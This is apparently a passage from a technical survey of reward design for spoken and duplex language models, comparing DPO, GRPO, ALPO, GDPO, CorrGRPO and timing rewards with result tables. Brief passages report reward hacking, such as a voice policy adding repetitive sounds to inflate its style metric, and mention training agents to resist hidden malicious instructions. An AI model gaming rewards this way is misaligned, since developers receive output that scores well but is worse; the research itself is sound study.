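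Suppose a reply has 12 text tokens and 300 speech tokens. If the log ratio of every speech token in the better reply rises by 0.05, the speech term grows by 15, the same amount as if the log ratio of every text token had risen by 1.25. With $\beta = 0.1$, the weight on the pair then falls from 0.5 to 0.18. DPO would then update much less on the pair, although the policy is no more likely than before to choose the better words.

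Arora and colleagues also tried applying the coherence pairs to text and speech together, and adding a supervised loss on the speech. Neither improved on training with the text term alone, which gave the strongest and most stable gains. They report this in a footnote without scores, so the size of the differences is unclear.

The split assigns rewards to tokens, not to parts of the network. The same parameters produce text and speech, so an update meant to improve the text can still change the voice.

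### Whole-reply labels for a duplex system

A duplex system produces its reply in two-second blocks, while the judges score the reply as a whole. Arora and colleagues keep the whole-reply labels and add up the log-probabilities of the blocks:

$$\log \pi(Y \mid H) = \sum_b \log \pi(Y_b \mid H_b)$$

Here $Y_b$ is block $b$ of the reply $Y$, and $H$ is the conversation up to this turn. $H_b$ also includes what both sides have said in the turn's earlier blocks. The sum replaces the reply's log-probability in the DPO loss, so individual fragments don't need their own coherence scores.

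Suppose two replies both open with the block "I'm so sorry". The better reply then asks about the dog, while the worse one talks about dogs in general. Counting only the text, the better reply's blocks have log ratios of 0.2, 0.6 and 0.4, which sum to 1.2. The worse reply's blocks have log ratios of 0.2, −1.1 and −0.9, which sum to −1.8. The gap is 3.0, so with $\beta = 0.1$ the loss is 0.554.

The update gives every block the same weight, here 0.43, whichever block contains the mistake. The shared opening has the same log ratio in both replies, so it cancels. But if the worse reply had begun with a different, equally kind sentence, training would make that sentence less likely too. Training can therefore still penalize good blocks in a long reply for mistakes in other blocks.

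After this training, the duplex model's replies scored better on automatic measures of their text. But none of the four sets of pairs rewards good timing, so the method does not directly train the system to choose when to speak.

### Updating only the words

Some developers exclude speech tokens from preference training. *Step-Audio-AQAA* (2025) describes an early case, a model that alternates between text and audio tokens. Its developers found that DPO on all tokens caused mismatches between the text and the audio. They suspected that DPO had damaged the model's ability to produce speech, so they removed the audio tokens from the loss.

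To find out why this happens, Chen and colleagues, in *WavAlign*, computed one gradient from the text tokens and another from the speech tokens, then measured the cosine similarity between them in every layer of the network. Cosine similarity is 1 if the gradients point the same way, −1 if they point in opposite directions, and 0 if they are at right angles. It averaged close to zero but varied widely between updates. Under preference training, the text gradient was also much larger.

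A similarity near zero means that the text and speech gradients are nearly at right angles, so a small update that improves the words leaves the speech loss roughly unchanged, and better words need not make the speech worse. Random directions in a network with billions of parameters also tend to be nearly at right angles. Chen and colleagues attribute the damage to noise in the speech updates. One score for the whole reply changes a long series of speech tokens, most of which had little to do with the score, and the errors build up until they disturb the rhythm and timbre of the voice. They also found that AI judges rank sound less reliably than meaning, which gives them another reason not to train speech on rewards.

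Their method applies GRPO to text tokens only and relies on supervised training to keep the speech stable:

$$\mathcal{L} = (1-\lambda)\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{supervised}} + \lambda\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{GRPO}}^{\text{text}}$$

The supervised loss covers both the text and the speech of example replies. At each step, the policy generates four replies of its own, and Gemini 2.5 Pro listens to them and scores them from 1 to 5. A gate then computes the weight $\lambda$ from the scores $R$:

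$$\lambda_{\text{raw}} = 0.8 \cdot \sigma\big(k\,(R_{\max} - 3)\big) \cdot \frac{\text{Var}(R)}{4}$$

- The factor 0.8 is a cap, which leaves supervised training at least a fifth of the weight.
- The factor with $\sigma$ is large if the best reply scores well above 3, the middle of the scale, and small if every reply is poor. The constant $k$ sets how sharp the change is.
- The last factor is the variance of the scores divided by 4, the largest variance possible on this scale. It is zero if all the replies score the same, since GRPO could then learn nothing from them.

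With $k = 1$, scores of 2, 3, 4 and 5 give GRPO a weight of 0.22, while four scores of 2 give it a weight of zero and leave only supervised training. To prevent sudden jumps, the weight at each step is 90% of the previous weight plus 10% of the new value. If the judge's scores vary about as much as people's ratings of the meaning of VITA-Audio's replies did, the weight on GRPO will usually stay below about 0.21. Measured by the weights, the method is then mostly supervised training with a modest amount of preference training.

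Chen and colleagues trained on about 13,500 spoken instructions. Each system's column in the table gives its average on OpenAudioBench, which tests knowledge and reasoning, followed by its average on VStyle, which tests expressive speech.

| Training | VITA-Audio | Kimi-Audio |
|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 55.0 / 2.55 | 69.1 / 2.56 |
| Supervised | 50.7 / 2.59 | 64.9 / 2.71 |
| DPO on all tokens | 35.1 / 1.22 | 61.8 / 1.70 |
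| DPO on text tokens | 54.4 / 2.56 | not reported |
| GRPO on all tokens | 55.4 / 2.43 | 69.2 / 2.65 |
| GRPO on text tokens | 56.2 / 2.56 | not reported |
| Supervised plus text-only GRPO, with gate | 57.6 / 2.91 | 70.8 / 2.90 |

DPO on all tokens more than halved VITA-Audio's expressiveness score, from 2.55 to 1.22, while DPO on text tokens alone left it at 2.56. Within that average, text-only DPO raised the empathy score from 4.01 to 4.38 but lowered the score for control of acoustic attributes from 2.26 to 2.03. It also lowered the score on AdvBench, a safety test, from 94.1 to 71.3. Restricting DPO to text tokens keeps the voice from collapsing, but it can't prevent the text itself from getting worse.

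How Chen and colleagues built their DPO pairs probably contributed to the collapse. They chose the best and worst of eight replies by the average of a meaning score and a sound score, so the two replies could differ in both text and voice. Training on all tokens applied the same label to both, so if a reply was chosen only for its words, DPO would still make its recording more likely. Arora and colleagues hold the text fixed in their audio pairs, which makes those pairs a fairer test of whether preference training can improve speech.

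GRPO on all tokens did much less damage. VITA-Audio lost 0.12 points of expressiveness, while Kimi-Audio gained 0.09 and kept its knowledge. So preference updates to speech tokens are not always harmful, even with a shared score.

Another experiment on VITA-Audio varied which tokens GRPO updated and how the researchers set the weights. The reasoning score is the average of four VoiceBench tests.

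| Tokens updated by GRPO | Weights | Reasoning | Expressiveness |
|---|---|---|---|
| No training | – | 51.9 | 2.55 |
| All | Half supervised, half GRPO | 48.7 | 2.48 |
| All | Set by the gate | 48.8 | 2.50 |
| Text only | Half supervised, half GRPO | 52.6 | 2.60 |
| Text only | 70% supervised, 30% GRPO | 49.9 | 2.72 |
| Text only | Set by the gate, without smoothing | 53.2 | 2.53 |
| Text only | Set by the gate | 55.2 | 2.92 |

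Both mixtures that updated all tokens ended below the original model on reasoning and expressiveness. With equal weights, restricting GRPO to the text raised reasoning by 3.9 points and expressiveness by 0.12. The gate helped considerably when GRPO updated only the text, but made almost no difference when GRPO updated all tokens. With fixed weights, more supervised training improved expressiveness and worsened reasoning. The gated version did better on both than either fixed-weight mixture, so that trade-off came at least partly from the training recipe.

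In a blind test with 80 items, people preferred the finished model to the original VITA-Audio 69% of the time, preferred the original 18% of the time, and rated the rest as ties. They also preferred the finished model's speech when asked about naturalness alone. The test did not include a version trained on all tokens, so it supports the method as a whole but not the choice to update only the text.

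### A separate advantage for words and for sound

When preference training covers only the text, the model can learn to speak only by imitating recorded examples. *Towards More Expressive Spoken LLMs* (Lin, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) argues that this is a poor way to learn expression, because a sentence can be spoken well in many ways and each example contains only one. In the paper's supervised training, the loss on text tokens fell much faster than the loss on speech tokens, and the speech's emotional similarity to the reference recordings soon stopped improving.

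The study used Step-Audio-2-mini, an open model that alternates between text and speech tokens, and its own dataset, ParaIntent, which contains 140,000 synthetic training examples in Chinese. Each example has a spoken query and a reply. In half of them, the words make the user's intention clear, and in the other half, the tone of voice matters more. A language model, GLM-5, scores the text of each reply. The sound reward measures how closely the emotion in the speech matches that of a reference recording and the typical pattern for the intended emotion.

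The researchers first ran ordinary GRPO on a weighted sum of the two rewards, using six weightings that ranged from twice as much weight on text to sixteen times as much on sound. As the weight on sound increased, the emotional measures improved and the text measures fell. Some trade-off would be expected here even if the two qualities didn't conflict. When sound has sixteen times the weight, the shared advantage mostly reflects the sound score, so the training signal for the text tokens contains little information about which words were better.

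Their alternative is acoustic-lexical decoupled policy optimization (ALPO). It computes GRPO's advantage separately for the text reward and the sound reward, then applies the first only to text tokens and the second only to speech tokens. A third reward checks the output format and applies only to the tokens that mark it. In the example with four replies, the reply with kind words in a flat voice would get +1 on its text tokens and −1 on its speech tokens, so training would make the words more likely and the flat delivery less likely.

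Lin and colleagues tested each model on 14,000 synthetic queries and 4,200 queries that five people recorded. The table gives scores out of 100, with the synthetic result first. "Text-only GRPO mix" is their version of the method from *WavAlign*.

| Training | Meets the user's intention | Quality of the text | Correct emotion | Emotional similarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 41.5 / 37.2 | 45.9 / 40.0 | 57.9 / 45.9 | 42.2 / 41.9 |
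| Supervised | 91.7 / 79.1 | 84.0 / 73.8 | 88.1 / 66.2 | 43.0 / 42.4 |
| DPO | 91.3 / 82.4 | 83.5 / 72.4 | 89.2 / 71.3 | 45.3 / 44.7 |
| GRPO, shared advantage | 92.0 / 79.7 | 84.6 / 74.4 | 87.4 / 69.3 | 49.4 / 48.7 |
| Text-only GRPO mix | 87.6 / 77.4 | 80.4 / 72.9 | 72.9 / 62.9 | 45.4 / 44.3 |
| ALPO | 92.3 / 81.6 | 85.5 / 77.8 | 88.7 / 71.8 | 51.9 / 51.3 |

ALPO beats shared-advantage GRPO on all eight figures. Emotional similarity rises by about 2.5 points on both test sets, but this measure is also the reward for sound, so part of the gain may come from exploiting that reward. The text-quality result is better evidence because its judge, the language model DeepSeek-V4-Pro, played no part in training. ALPO leads on text quality by 0.9 points on synthetic queries and 3.4 on recorded ones.

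To find out what caused the improvement, the researchers normalised the rewards separately but still applied all the advantages to every token. On synthetic queries, this scored 90.5 for intention, 84.3 for text quality, 87.8 for correct emotion and 49.3 for similarity, which is no better overall than ordinary GRPO. The gains appeared only when each advantage was applied just to the tokens its reward judged.

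Besides routing the rewards, ALPO changes how the loss is averaged. Ordinary GRPO averages it over all the tokens of a reply, whereas ALPO averages over the text tokens and the speech tokens separately and adds the results, so a text token's weight no longer shrinks as the speech gets longer. The ablation does not test this change alone, so the new averaging may account for part of the improvement.

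Five Chinese speakers also rated whole replies to 50 synthetic and 50 recorded queries from 0 to 5. ALPO scored 4.78 on the synthetic queries and 4.72 on the recorded ones, compared with 4.32 and 4.24 for GRPO and 3.90 and 3.54 for supervised training. The difference between ALPO and GRPO was smaller when Gemini 3.1 Pro compared pairs of systems on the synthetic queries. ALPO won 63.0% of its comparisons overall and GRPO won 61.5%, and the two were nearly tied on the text alone.

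ALPO clearly reduces the shortfall from combining these two rewards, but the experiment cannot show whether any remains. To find out, Lin and colleagues would have needed to train one model on only the text reward and another on only the sound reward. They also left out the KL penalty and tested only on ParaIntent. Given what Yang and colleagues saw on VoiceBench without that penalty, the model may have lost general abilities that ParaIntent does not measure.

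### Choosing the tokens for each reward

Some rewards are better sent to both the text and the speech than to only one of them. *DuraS2ST* (2026) trains a system that translates speech into speech of matching length. It sends the duration reward only to the speech tokens, so a recording that is too long does not count against a good written translation. It sends the translation-quality reward to both text and speech, because both affect quality. If a correct written translation is garbled when spoken, the error is in the speech tokens, and a text-only reward would miss it.

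Developers can also use the model's own predictions to decide which tokens a reward should affect. *Each Reward to Its Relevant Tokens* (Zhai, Wang and colleagues, 2026) does this for written tasks such as database queries and tool calls. After the policy has written a reply, it processes the reply twice, once with the information behind one reward, such as an error message from the database, and once without it. The tokens whose predicted probabilities change most receive more of that reward's advantage. The method distributes half of each advantage according to these changes and spreads the other half evenly across the reply.

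A seven-billion-parameter model trained with ALPO averaged 73.2% accuracy on database queries, compared with 71.6% for separate normalisation alone. When Zhai and colleagues shuffled the weights among the tokens of each reply, accuracy fell to 71.0%, so the gain depended on which tokens received the credit. Using one relevance pattern for all the rewards gave 72.6%. These results come from tasks with automatic checks, not from conversation, but they support the main idea behind ALPO. The method also needs information that developers can write as text. An error message easily meets that requirement, but a UTMOS score doesn't show which part of the recording sounded bad.

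### Should a reward train the sound at all?

Experiments by Lin and colleagues suggest that training the speech on its own reward works better than leaving it to supervised examples. Their version of the *WavAlign* method scored below ALPO on every measure, and below plain supervised training on every measure except emotional similarity. Chen and colleagues, however, found that their mix beat supervised training on both knowledge and expressiveness.

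That comparison rests on one model, one dataset and one training run for each method. The dataset is Chinese, consists of single exchanges, and is mainly synthetic. The listeners did not rate the *WavAlign* version, so its low scores come only from automatic judges. Its score for correct emotion is particularly odd, because the mix reached only 72.9 on synthetic queries, while supervised training alone reached 88.1 without any sound reward. A missing sound reward therefore can't explain the drop. The balance between the two losses may have been wrong for this model, or the run may have gone badly.

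*WavAlign* doesn't settle the question either. Chen and colleagues compared text-only training with training in which one score updated all the tokens, but they didn't test a sound reward that updated only the speech tokens. Their results therefore count against using one score for both words and sound, which ALPO also avoids.

Much of the disagreement may come from differences in the quality of the sound reward. Chen and colleagues used a general audio model that ranked the sound of replies only slightly better than chance on VITA-Audio. Lin and colleagues had a known target emotion and a matching recording for each query, and their measure of emotional similarity had a correlation of 0.68 with human ratings of emotion. The two groups measured agreement differently, so the figures are not directly comparable, but judging a known emotion is a narrower task than judging a whole delivery. A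 developer with a dependable measure of one aspect of the voice has good reason to train the speech tokens on it. If the measure is poor, supervised examples are safer, because routing also trains the speech tokens on the judge's errors. Neither group tested this explanation by varying the quality of the sound judge while keeping the rest of the training fixed.

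## Combining the signals in online reinforcement learning

Routing works when two rewards apply to different tokens, but coherence, politeness and safety all depend on a reply's words. Rewards for these qualities have to train the same tokens, so developers must combine the scores. In online training, they usually add the scores and run GRPO on the total. *RealWorldShop* (2026), which trains a conversational shopping agent, adds scores for completing the task, keeping to the product catalogue, meeting the shopper's constraints and using tools correctly, then subtracts a penalty for invalid steps.

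In offline training on pooled preference pairs, the size of each dataset acts as its weight. In online training, developers set the weights directly, but GRPO rescales the total reward within each group of replies, which can partly undo the intended weighting.

### Why adding the scores first loses information

*GDPO* (Liu, Dong and colleagues, 2026) uses two replies and two yes-or-no rewards to demonstrate the problem, so each reply earns a total of 0, 1 or 2. One reward might check whether a reply answers the question, and the other whether it is polite.

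| Totals of the two replies | Advantages when GRPO normalizes the sum | Advantages when each reward is normalized first |
|---|---|---|
| 0 and 1 | −0.71 and +0.71 | −0.71 and +0.71 |
| 0 and 2 | −0.71 and +0.71 | −1.41 and +1.41 |
| 1 and 2 | −0.71 and +0.71 | −0.71 and +0.71 |
| 1 and 1 | 0 and 0 | 0 and 0 |

With totals of 0 and 2, the better reply is 1 point above the mean and the standard deviation is 1.41, which gives 0.71. With totals of 0 and 1, the distance from the mean and the standard deviation are both half as large, so the result is the same. (Liu and colleagues divide by $G-1$ to compute the standard deviation. Dividing by $G$ would give 1 instead of 0.71.) GRPO therefore pushes the policy as hard towards a reply that is better in one way as towards a reply that is better in both.

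Their remedy, group reward-decoupled normalization policy optimization (GDPO), normalizes each reward within the group before adding:

$$A_i = \sum_k w_k\,\frac{r_{k,i} - \text{mean}(r_k)}{\text{std}(r_k)}$$

Here $r_{k,i}$ is the score of reply $i$ on reward $k$, and $w_k$ is that reward's weight. A second normalization, over all the replies in the training batch, keeps the advantages from growing as developers add rewards. Some runs failed to converge without this step.

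When two rewards trade off perfectly within a group, GDPO can favor one side only if the rewards have unequal weights. In an example from Liu and colleagues, two replies earn only the first reward and a third earns only the second. The normalized scores are 0.58, 0.58 and −1.15 on the first reward and exactly the opposite on the second, so with equal weights they cancel and every advantage is zero. Liu and colleagues write that GDPO gives these replies non-zero advantages, but this is true only with unequal weights.

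Separate normalization also gives every reward the same spread, whether or not the differences are meaningful. If the voice-quality scores in a group run from 2.30 to 2.31, GDPO gives them the same spread as scores that run from 2 to 4. If the voice-quality judge is noisy, this could turn a meaningless difference into a strong training signal.

Liu and colleagues tested GDPO on tool calling, mathematics and programming. None of these is a conversation task, and programs can compute all the rewards, so the results don't show how well the method works with unreliable AI judges. In tool calling, the policy has to call the right software function with the right arguments. One reward scores correctness from −3 to 3, and another scores the output format as 0 or 1. The figures are averages over five runs.

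| Model and training | Accuracy | Correct format |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion parameters, before training | 17.9% | 4.7% |
| GRPO on the sum | 30.2% | 76.3% |
| GRPO without dividing by the standard deviation | 29.3% | 0% |
| GDPO | 32.8% | 80.7% |
| 3 billion parameters, before training | 31.9% | 58.4% |
| GRPO on the sum | 39.2% | 81.6% |
| GDPO | 40.9% | 82.2% |

GDPO improved both qualities, but only slightly on the larger model. Leaving out the division by the standard deviation also gives the first two rows of the two-reply example different advantages (±0.5 and ±1), but the models trained this way never learned the format. In the ALPO experiments on speech, separate normalization alone did not help.

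### When one reward is easier than another

The mathematics experiment used one reward for correct answers and another for answers of at most 4,000 tokens. Writing less is much easier than solving harder problems, and the policies earned nearly the full length reward within about 100 training steps. Correctness fell over the same period, then recovered with GDPO. With GRPO on the smallest model, correctness recovered less and began to fall again after about 400 steps.

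All three models that Liu and colleagues trained became less accurate on AIME, a difficult American mathematics competition, but the drops were smaller with GDPO than with GRPO. The smallest model fell from 29.8% to 23.1% with GRPO and to 29.4% with GDPO. Another fell from 55.4% to 50.2% with GRPO and 53.1% with GDPO, and the third from 63.7% to 54.6% with GRPO and 56.9% with GDPO. The researchers trained no model on correctness alone, so it is unknown how much of the drop the length reward caused.

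With the seven-billion-parameter model, lowering the weight on length from 1 to 0.75 or 0.5 hardly changed how many AIME answers ran over the limit. Only a weight of 0.25 had a clear effect.

The GRPO formula suggests one reason. Suppose every reply to a hard problem is wrong. The correctness reward is then zero for the whole group, so the total reward is the length reward times its weight. Dividing by the standard deviation cancels the weight, so a weight of 0.25 gives exactly the same advantages as a weight of 1. Liu and colleagues filtered out some uninformative groups during training, so this may not have happened often in their runs. GDPO avoids the cancellation by applying its weights after normalizing each reward. But even a reward with a small weight can eventually bring the policy to an easy target if little opposes it.

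A *conditional reward* gives a reply the length reward only if its answer is also correct. Under the plain sum, a short wrong answer and a long correct answer both score 1, so the policy can earn reward by giving up on a problem quickly. With the condition, every wrong answer scores 0, a long correct answer scores 1, and a short correct answer scores 2.

The table gives results for the seven-billion-parameter model. Each cell shows accuracy, then the share of answers over the length limit. The last column averages AIME and four other mathematics tests.

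| Training | AIME | Average of five tests |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 55.4% / 85.6% | 68.0% / 54.2% |
| GRPO, plain length reward | 50.2% / 2.1% | 68.3% / 0.9% |
| GDPO, plain length reward | 53.1% / 0.2% | 68.9% / 0.2% |
| GRPO, conditional length reward | 53.3% / 29.2% | 68.3% / 10.7% |
| GDPO, conditional length reward | 57.7% / 12.3% | 70.3% / 4.9% |

With GDPO and the conditional reward, the model improved on its starting accuracy and length on all five tests. The regression on AIME therefore came from how the rewards were combined, not from an unavoidable conflict between short answers and correct ones. However, 12.3% of AIME answers exceeded the length limit, up from 0.2%. The weights also became more useful, because lowering the weight on length steadily raised the share of long answers.

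In conversation, a developer could reward brevity only when the coherence judge gives a reply more than 6 out of 10. Without that condition, the policy might learn to answer everything with "Yeah, I know". But near the threshold, an error of a few tenths of a point in the judge's score can switch the brevity reward on or off, so conditions work best where the check is reliable. *Learning from Online User Feedback for Shopping Agents* (2026) uses a reliable check, on the reply's format. Its agent scores −1 if the reply breaks the required format, and otherwise gets a reward based on how high it ranked the product that the shopper went on to buy.

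In the programming experiment, Liu and colleagues also compared training on two rewards, one for passing tests and a conditional one for length, with training on those two plus a third for code that runs without errors. Under GDPO, adding the third reward cut the share of programs with errors on all four test sets, from 13.2% to 2.5% in the best case. It also lowered the share of tests passed on all four sets, by 0.2 to 3.3 percentage points. Under GRPO, adding it raised the share of tests passed on three of the four. All these models passed far more tests than they had before training, so any loss from the extra reward only made the improvement smaller.

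### A gate against expressive nonsense

The same idea can stop a speech policy from becoming more expressive but less accurate in speaking its lines. Ren, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating and Rewarding LALMs for Expressive Role-Play TTS via Mean Continuation Log-Probability*, trained a system to voice characters from Chinese television dramas. The system receives the lines to speak, a description of the scene and characters, and earlier turns of the dialogue. Since the words are fixed, the rewards concern only how the system speaks them.

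The style reward relies on a separate speech model. The researchers feed it the generated recording, repeat the text, and measure the average log-probability that it assigns to the tokens of the actor's real performance. A higher value, $M$, means that the real performance is a more likely continuation, which suggests a similar style. For intelligibility, they use the *character error rate* ($\text{CER}$), the counterpart of word error rate for Chinese. The reward is

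$$R = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{if } \text{CER} > 0.2 \\ M + 15 - 10\,\text{CER} & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

$M$ is typically near −4.7, so a perfectly clear recording receives a reward of about 10.3. A recording with a 20% error rate receives 8.3, and one with a slightly higher error rate receives zero.

Ren and colleagues also trained the system on each reward alone, so their results directly compare single-reward and joint training. Forty-eight Chinese speakers rated how well the delivery suited the scene and character on a scale from 0.5 to 5. The automatic scores come from tests in which the system received the audio of the earlier turns.

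| Training | Character errors | Style score $M$ | Listeners' rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised only | 3.3% | −4.725 | 3.18 |
| Style reward only | 61.1% | −4.590 | 1.15 |
| Intelligibility reward only | 0.8% | −4.752 | 2.33 |
| Both rewards, with the gate | 1.1% | −4.636 | 3.58 |

The jointly trained system scored slightly lower on each automatic measure than the system trained for that quality alone. Listeners nevertheless preferred it by a wide margin, and rated both single-reward systems below the supervised one. The style-only system learned to add fixed, repetitive sounds to the ends of its utterances, which raised $M$ but made the speech unintelligible. Its lead on style therefore came largely from exploiting $M$. The intelligibility-only system spoke clearly but flatly, and its style score fell below that of the supervised system. In this case, training on both rewards prevented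 the regression that each caused alone.

The experiment does not isolate the effect of the gate, because the style-only run also dropped the ordinary penalty for errors. That penalty is already strict, since one extra percentage point of errors lowers the reward by 0.1, slightly more than the whole improvement in style from supervised to joint training.

Under GRPO, the gate also weakens the style signal when a group contains an unintelligible recording. Suppose seven of eight recordings earn about 10 and one earns 0 for being unintelligible. The standard deviation is then about 3.3, so a style difference of 0.1 between two clear recordings changes their advantages by only 0.03, and the policy learns almost nothing about style from that group. Ren and colleagues see the gate as a curriculum, in which the policy has to become intelligible before it can improve its style, and the arithmetic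 supports this view. But a policy that often produces one garbled recording in eight would learn style very slowly.

### Scaling by correlation

Hu, Jing and colleagues (2026), in *CorrGRPO*, approach normalization differently. They begin by writing out the variance of a summed reward, whose square root is GRPO's denominator:

$$\text{Var}(R) = \sum_k \sum_l \sigma_k\,\sigma_l\,\rho_{kl}$$

Here $\sigma_k$ is the standard deviation of reward $k$ within the group, and $\rho_{kl}$ is the correlation between rewards $k$ and $l$. When rewards are positively correlated, the denominator grows and the advantages shrink. Hu and colleagues consider this useful because the size of each update adapts to how the rewards are related. They object that a reward with a wide numerical range dominates the sum. In their example with three rewards, one accounts for 91% of the sum despite being nearly unrelated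 to the other two.

Correlation-normalized GRPO (CorrGRPO) keeps the numerator and removes the standard deviations from the denominator:

$$A_i = \frac{R_i - \text{mean}(R)}{\sqrt{\sum_k \sum_l \rho_{kl}} + \varepsilon}$$

The small constant $\varepsilon$ prevents division by zero, and a reward that doesn't vary within the group adds nothing to the denominator. For two rewards that do vary, the square root is 2 if they are perfectly correlated and 1.41 if they are uncorrelated.

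This scales every advantage in a group by the same factor, so CorrGRPO ranks replies exactly as GRPO does and only changes how much each group contributes to the update. Liu and colleagues designed GDPO to make a reply that wins on both rewards count for more, and CorrGRPO does not restore that distinction. In the two-reply example, totals of 0 and 1 give advantages of ±0.5. Totals of 0 and 2 give the same advantages, because the two rewards agree perfectly in that case and the denominator doubles.

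CorrGRPO leaves two practical problems for conversation. A coherence score from 0 to 10 still outweighs a voice score from 1 to 5 in the numerator, so developers need to rescale their rewards first. And if two rewards rank a group of responses in exactly opposite ways, the denominator falls almost to zero. Unless the totals are tied, the advantages then become very large, and developers would have to cap them.

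Hu and colleagues compared the methods on code generation with seven rewards, including ones for valid syntax, passing all the tests and running fast. The table gives the average share of problems solved on four test sets.

| Parameters | Before training | GRPO | GDPO | CorrGRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion | 23.8% | 26.0% | 26.0% | 28.1% |
| 1.5 billion | 32.5% | 35.6% | 35.4% | 36.4% |
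| 3 billion | 41.9% | 43.3% | 43.4% | 45.6% |
| 7 billion | 47.6% | 47.3% | 48.9% | 51.5% |

CorrGRPO beat GDPO by 1.0 to 2.6 points. GDPO was no better than GRPO on the two smallest models and barely better on the third, so the advantage Liu and colleagues found for it does not hold for every set of rewards. Most of the rewards in this task build on one another, since code has to compile before it can pass a test. Discounting agreement between rewards may therefore help more here than it would with rewards that conflict.

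Hu and colleagues also trained agents to complete a user's task while ignoring malicious instructions hidden in the data they read. These goals can conflict, because an agent that refuses to act is safe but useless. On a test set the agents had not trained on, a seven-billion-parameter model completed 64.8% of ordinary tasks before training, 30.0% after GRPO and 59.8% after CorrGRPO. CorrGRPO thus avoided most of the loss by changing the scale of the updates. The two other models showed no such loss under GRPO. The comparison did not include GDPO.

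### Customer service: when mixed rewards oscillate

In *One Model, Multiple Goals*, Li, Xiang and colleagues (2026) study conversation directly, training text systems for customer service and sales at ByteDance, the company behind the Chinese video app Douyin. A reply about a loan has to use the customer's real credit limit and interest rate and also sound natural. The researchers first trained a policy on the sum of a reward for correct reasoning and a reward for response quality, and compared it with policies trained on each reward alone.

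The joint policy did worse on both qualities. It was also less stable, with the standard deviation over training steps rising from 0.030 to 0.073 for reasoning accuracy and from about 0.06–0.07 to 0.11–0.13 for response quality. Some individual cases improved under joint training, so the researchers do not regard the two goals as incompatible.

Their method, MORE, takes reasoning out of the sum. Each training step has two stages:

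1. The policy practises on questions about customer profiles, such as filling in a hidden credit limit or calculating the daily interest on a loan of 10,000 yuan. A correct answer earns 1 and a wrong one 0. The researchers then freeze a copy of the policy.
2. The policy writes several replies to a customer, and GRPO trains it on rewards for conversation only. The frozen copy serves as the reference model, so the KL penalty discourages the policy from losing what it has just learned about profiles.

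The second stage still combines several rewards. An AI judge, DeepSeek-R1, scores qualities including naturalness, consistency with the profile, faithfulness to the conversation and coverage of what the customer needs. MORE estimates the size of each reward's gradient, which measures how strongly that reward would change the policy. It ranks the $n$ rewards by this size and gives the reward in place $j$ a weight of $1 - (j-1)/n$. With four rewards, the weights are 1, 0.75, 0.5 and 0.25.

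This rule gives the most weight to the reward that already has the strongest effect, so it widens differences that GDPO would even out. That may suit conversations where one quality clearly needs attention. It could also favor a noisy judge, because random scores can produce large gradients too.

In a 14-day test on live traffic, MORE raised the share of sales conversations that led to a conversion by 16.5% in relative terms. In customer service, user satisfaction rose by 1.1% and transfers to human staff fell by 1.8%. These outcomes are more convincing than another judge's scores because the policy was not trained on them. But they measure the whole system, so they do not show how much of the improvement came from separating the two stages and how much from the changing weights.

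### Rewards for timing

Duplex systems add the question of when to speak. AdaptDuplex, which Zhou, Shang and colleagues (2026), in *AdaptDuplex*, built on Alibaba's Qwen3-Omni model, trains timing together with the quality of the reply. After several stages of supervised training, the researchers run GRPO on the equally weighted sum of three scores:

- The rhythm score penalises late replies, premature interruptions and missed backchannels, which are short signals of attention such as "uh-huh". A program computes it from timestamps.
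- The quality score combines a newer version of UTMOS for the voice with a language model's rating of whether the text is relevant.
- The third score comes from a language model that judges whether the system was right to start or cancel a request to an outside tool.

GRPO slightly improved a system that was already fairly good after supervised training. The share of interruptions the system handled correctly rose from 83% to 85%, and it stopped talking after 1.08 seconds instead of 1.20. Its score for speech that the user addressed to someone else rose from 0.37 to 0.44, while its score for background speech fell from 0.46 to 0.45. GPT-4o's rating of its replies after interruptions rose from 4.54 to 4.57 out of 5, so faster reactions did not make the replies less relevant. Zhou and colleagues do not report voice quality or the accuracy of tool requests before and after this stage, so it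 is unclear whether either got worse as the timing improved.

Li, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Decoupling Conversational Dynamics in Full-Duplex Spoken Models through Reinforcement Learning*, reward timing alone. They argue that duplex systems reason worse than turn-by-turn ones largely because training mixes what to say with when to say it. Their method, DuplexPO, selects short windows around important moments in recorded human conversations. The policy generates four continuations of each window, and their reward is

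$$R = \lambda_1 m_1 R_{\text{start}} + \lambda_2 m_2 R_{\text{backchannel}} + \lambda_3 m_3 R_{\text{stop}} + \lambda_4 R_{\text{pattern}}$$

The start reward is highest when the system begins at the same moment as the person in the recording, and falls faster for an early start than for a late one. The backchannel reward works similarly for short acknowledgements. The stop reward penalises continuing to talk after an interruption, and the pattern reward penalises other faults, such as a backchannel that goes on too long. Each switch $m$ is 1 if the window contains the relevant event and 0 otherwise. A window without an interruption therefore has no stop reward, which limits how often the rewards can compete.

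The researchers then kept the same windows and rewards but replaced GRPO with a DPO-style objective that used only the best and worst continuations. Fisher is a collection of telephone calls, Seamless contains conversations that are closer to question-and-answer exchanges, and Full-Duplex-Bench v3 tests models with hesitant users who pause and resume. The two supervised columns differ in whether training included conversations with natural human timing.

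| Measure | Supervised, without timing data | Supervised, with timing data | DPO-style | GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fisher: error in starting time | 0.98 s | 1.14 s | 0.81 s | 0.69 s |
| Fisher: turns ended on time | 92.1% | 78.9% | 93.6% | 98.7% |
| Fisher: backchannels given | 95.7% | 91.4% | 91.4% | 97.8% |
| Fisher: backchannels ended on time | 57.1% | 57.1% | 71.4% | 100% |
| Seamless: error in starting time | 1.22 s | 1.34 s | 1.00 s | 1.03 s |
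| Seamless: turns ended on time | 78.5% | 63.0% | 77.8% | 93.6% |
| Seamless: backchannels given | 92.2% | 83.2% | 95.8% | 99.5% |
| Seamless: backchannels ended on time | 79.4% | 63.4% | 84.7% | 93.3% |
| Full-Duplex-Bench v3: starts that interrupt the user | 8.0% | 4.0% | 4.0% | 5.0% |
| Full-Duplex-Bench v3: gives way before the user resumes | 64.8% | 93.3% | 93.3% | 100% |

GRPO did better on most measures, especially on stopping in time. The DPO-style version started slightly closer to the human timing on Seamless and interrupted users slightly less. Li and colleagues suggest that GRPO benefits from using all four continuations. A pair of the best and worst continuations also doesn't show which part of the reward separated them or by how much. The very large difference for backchannels on Fisher may come from only a few events, since 57.1% and 71.4% are 4/7 and 5/7, rounded.

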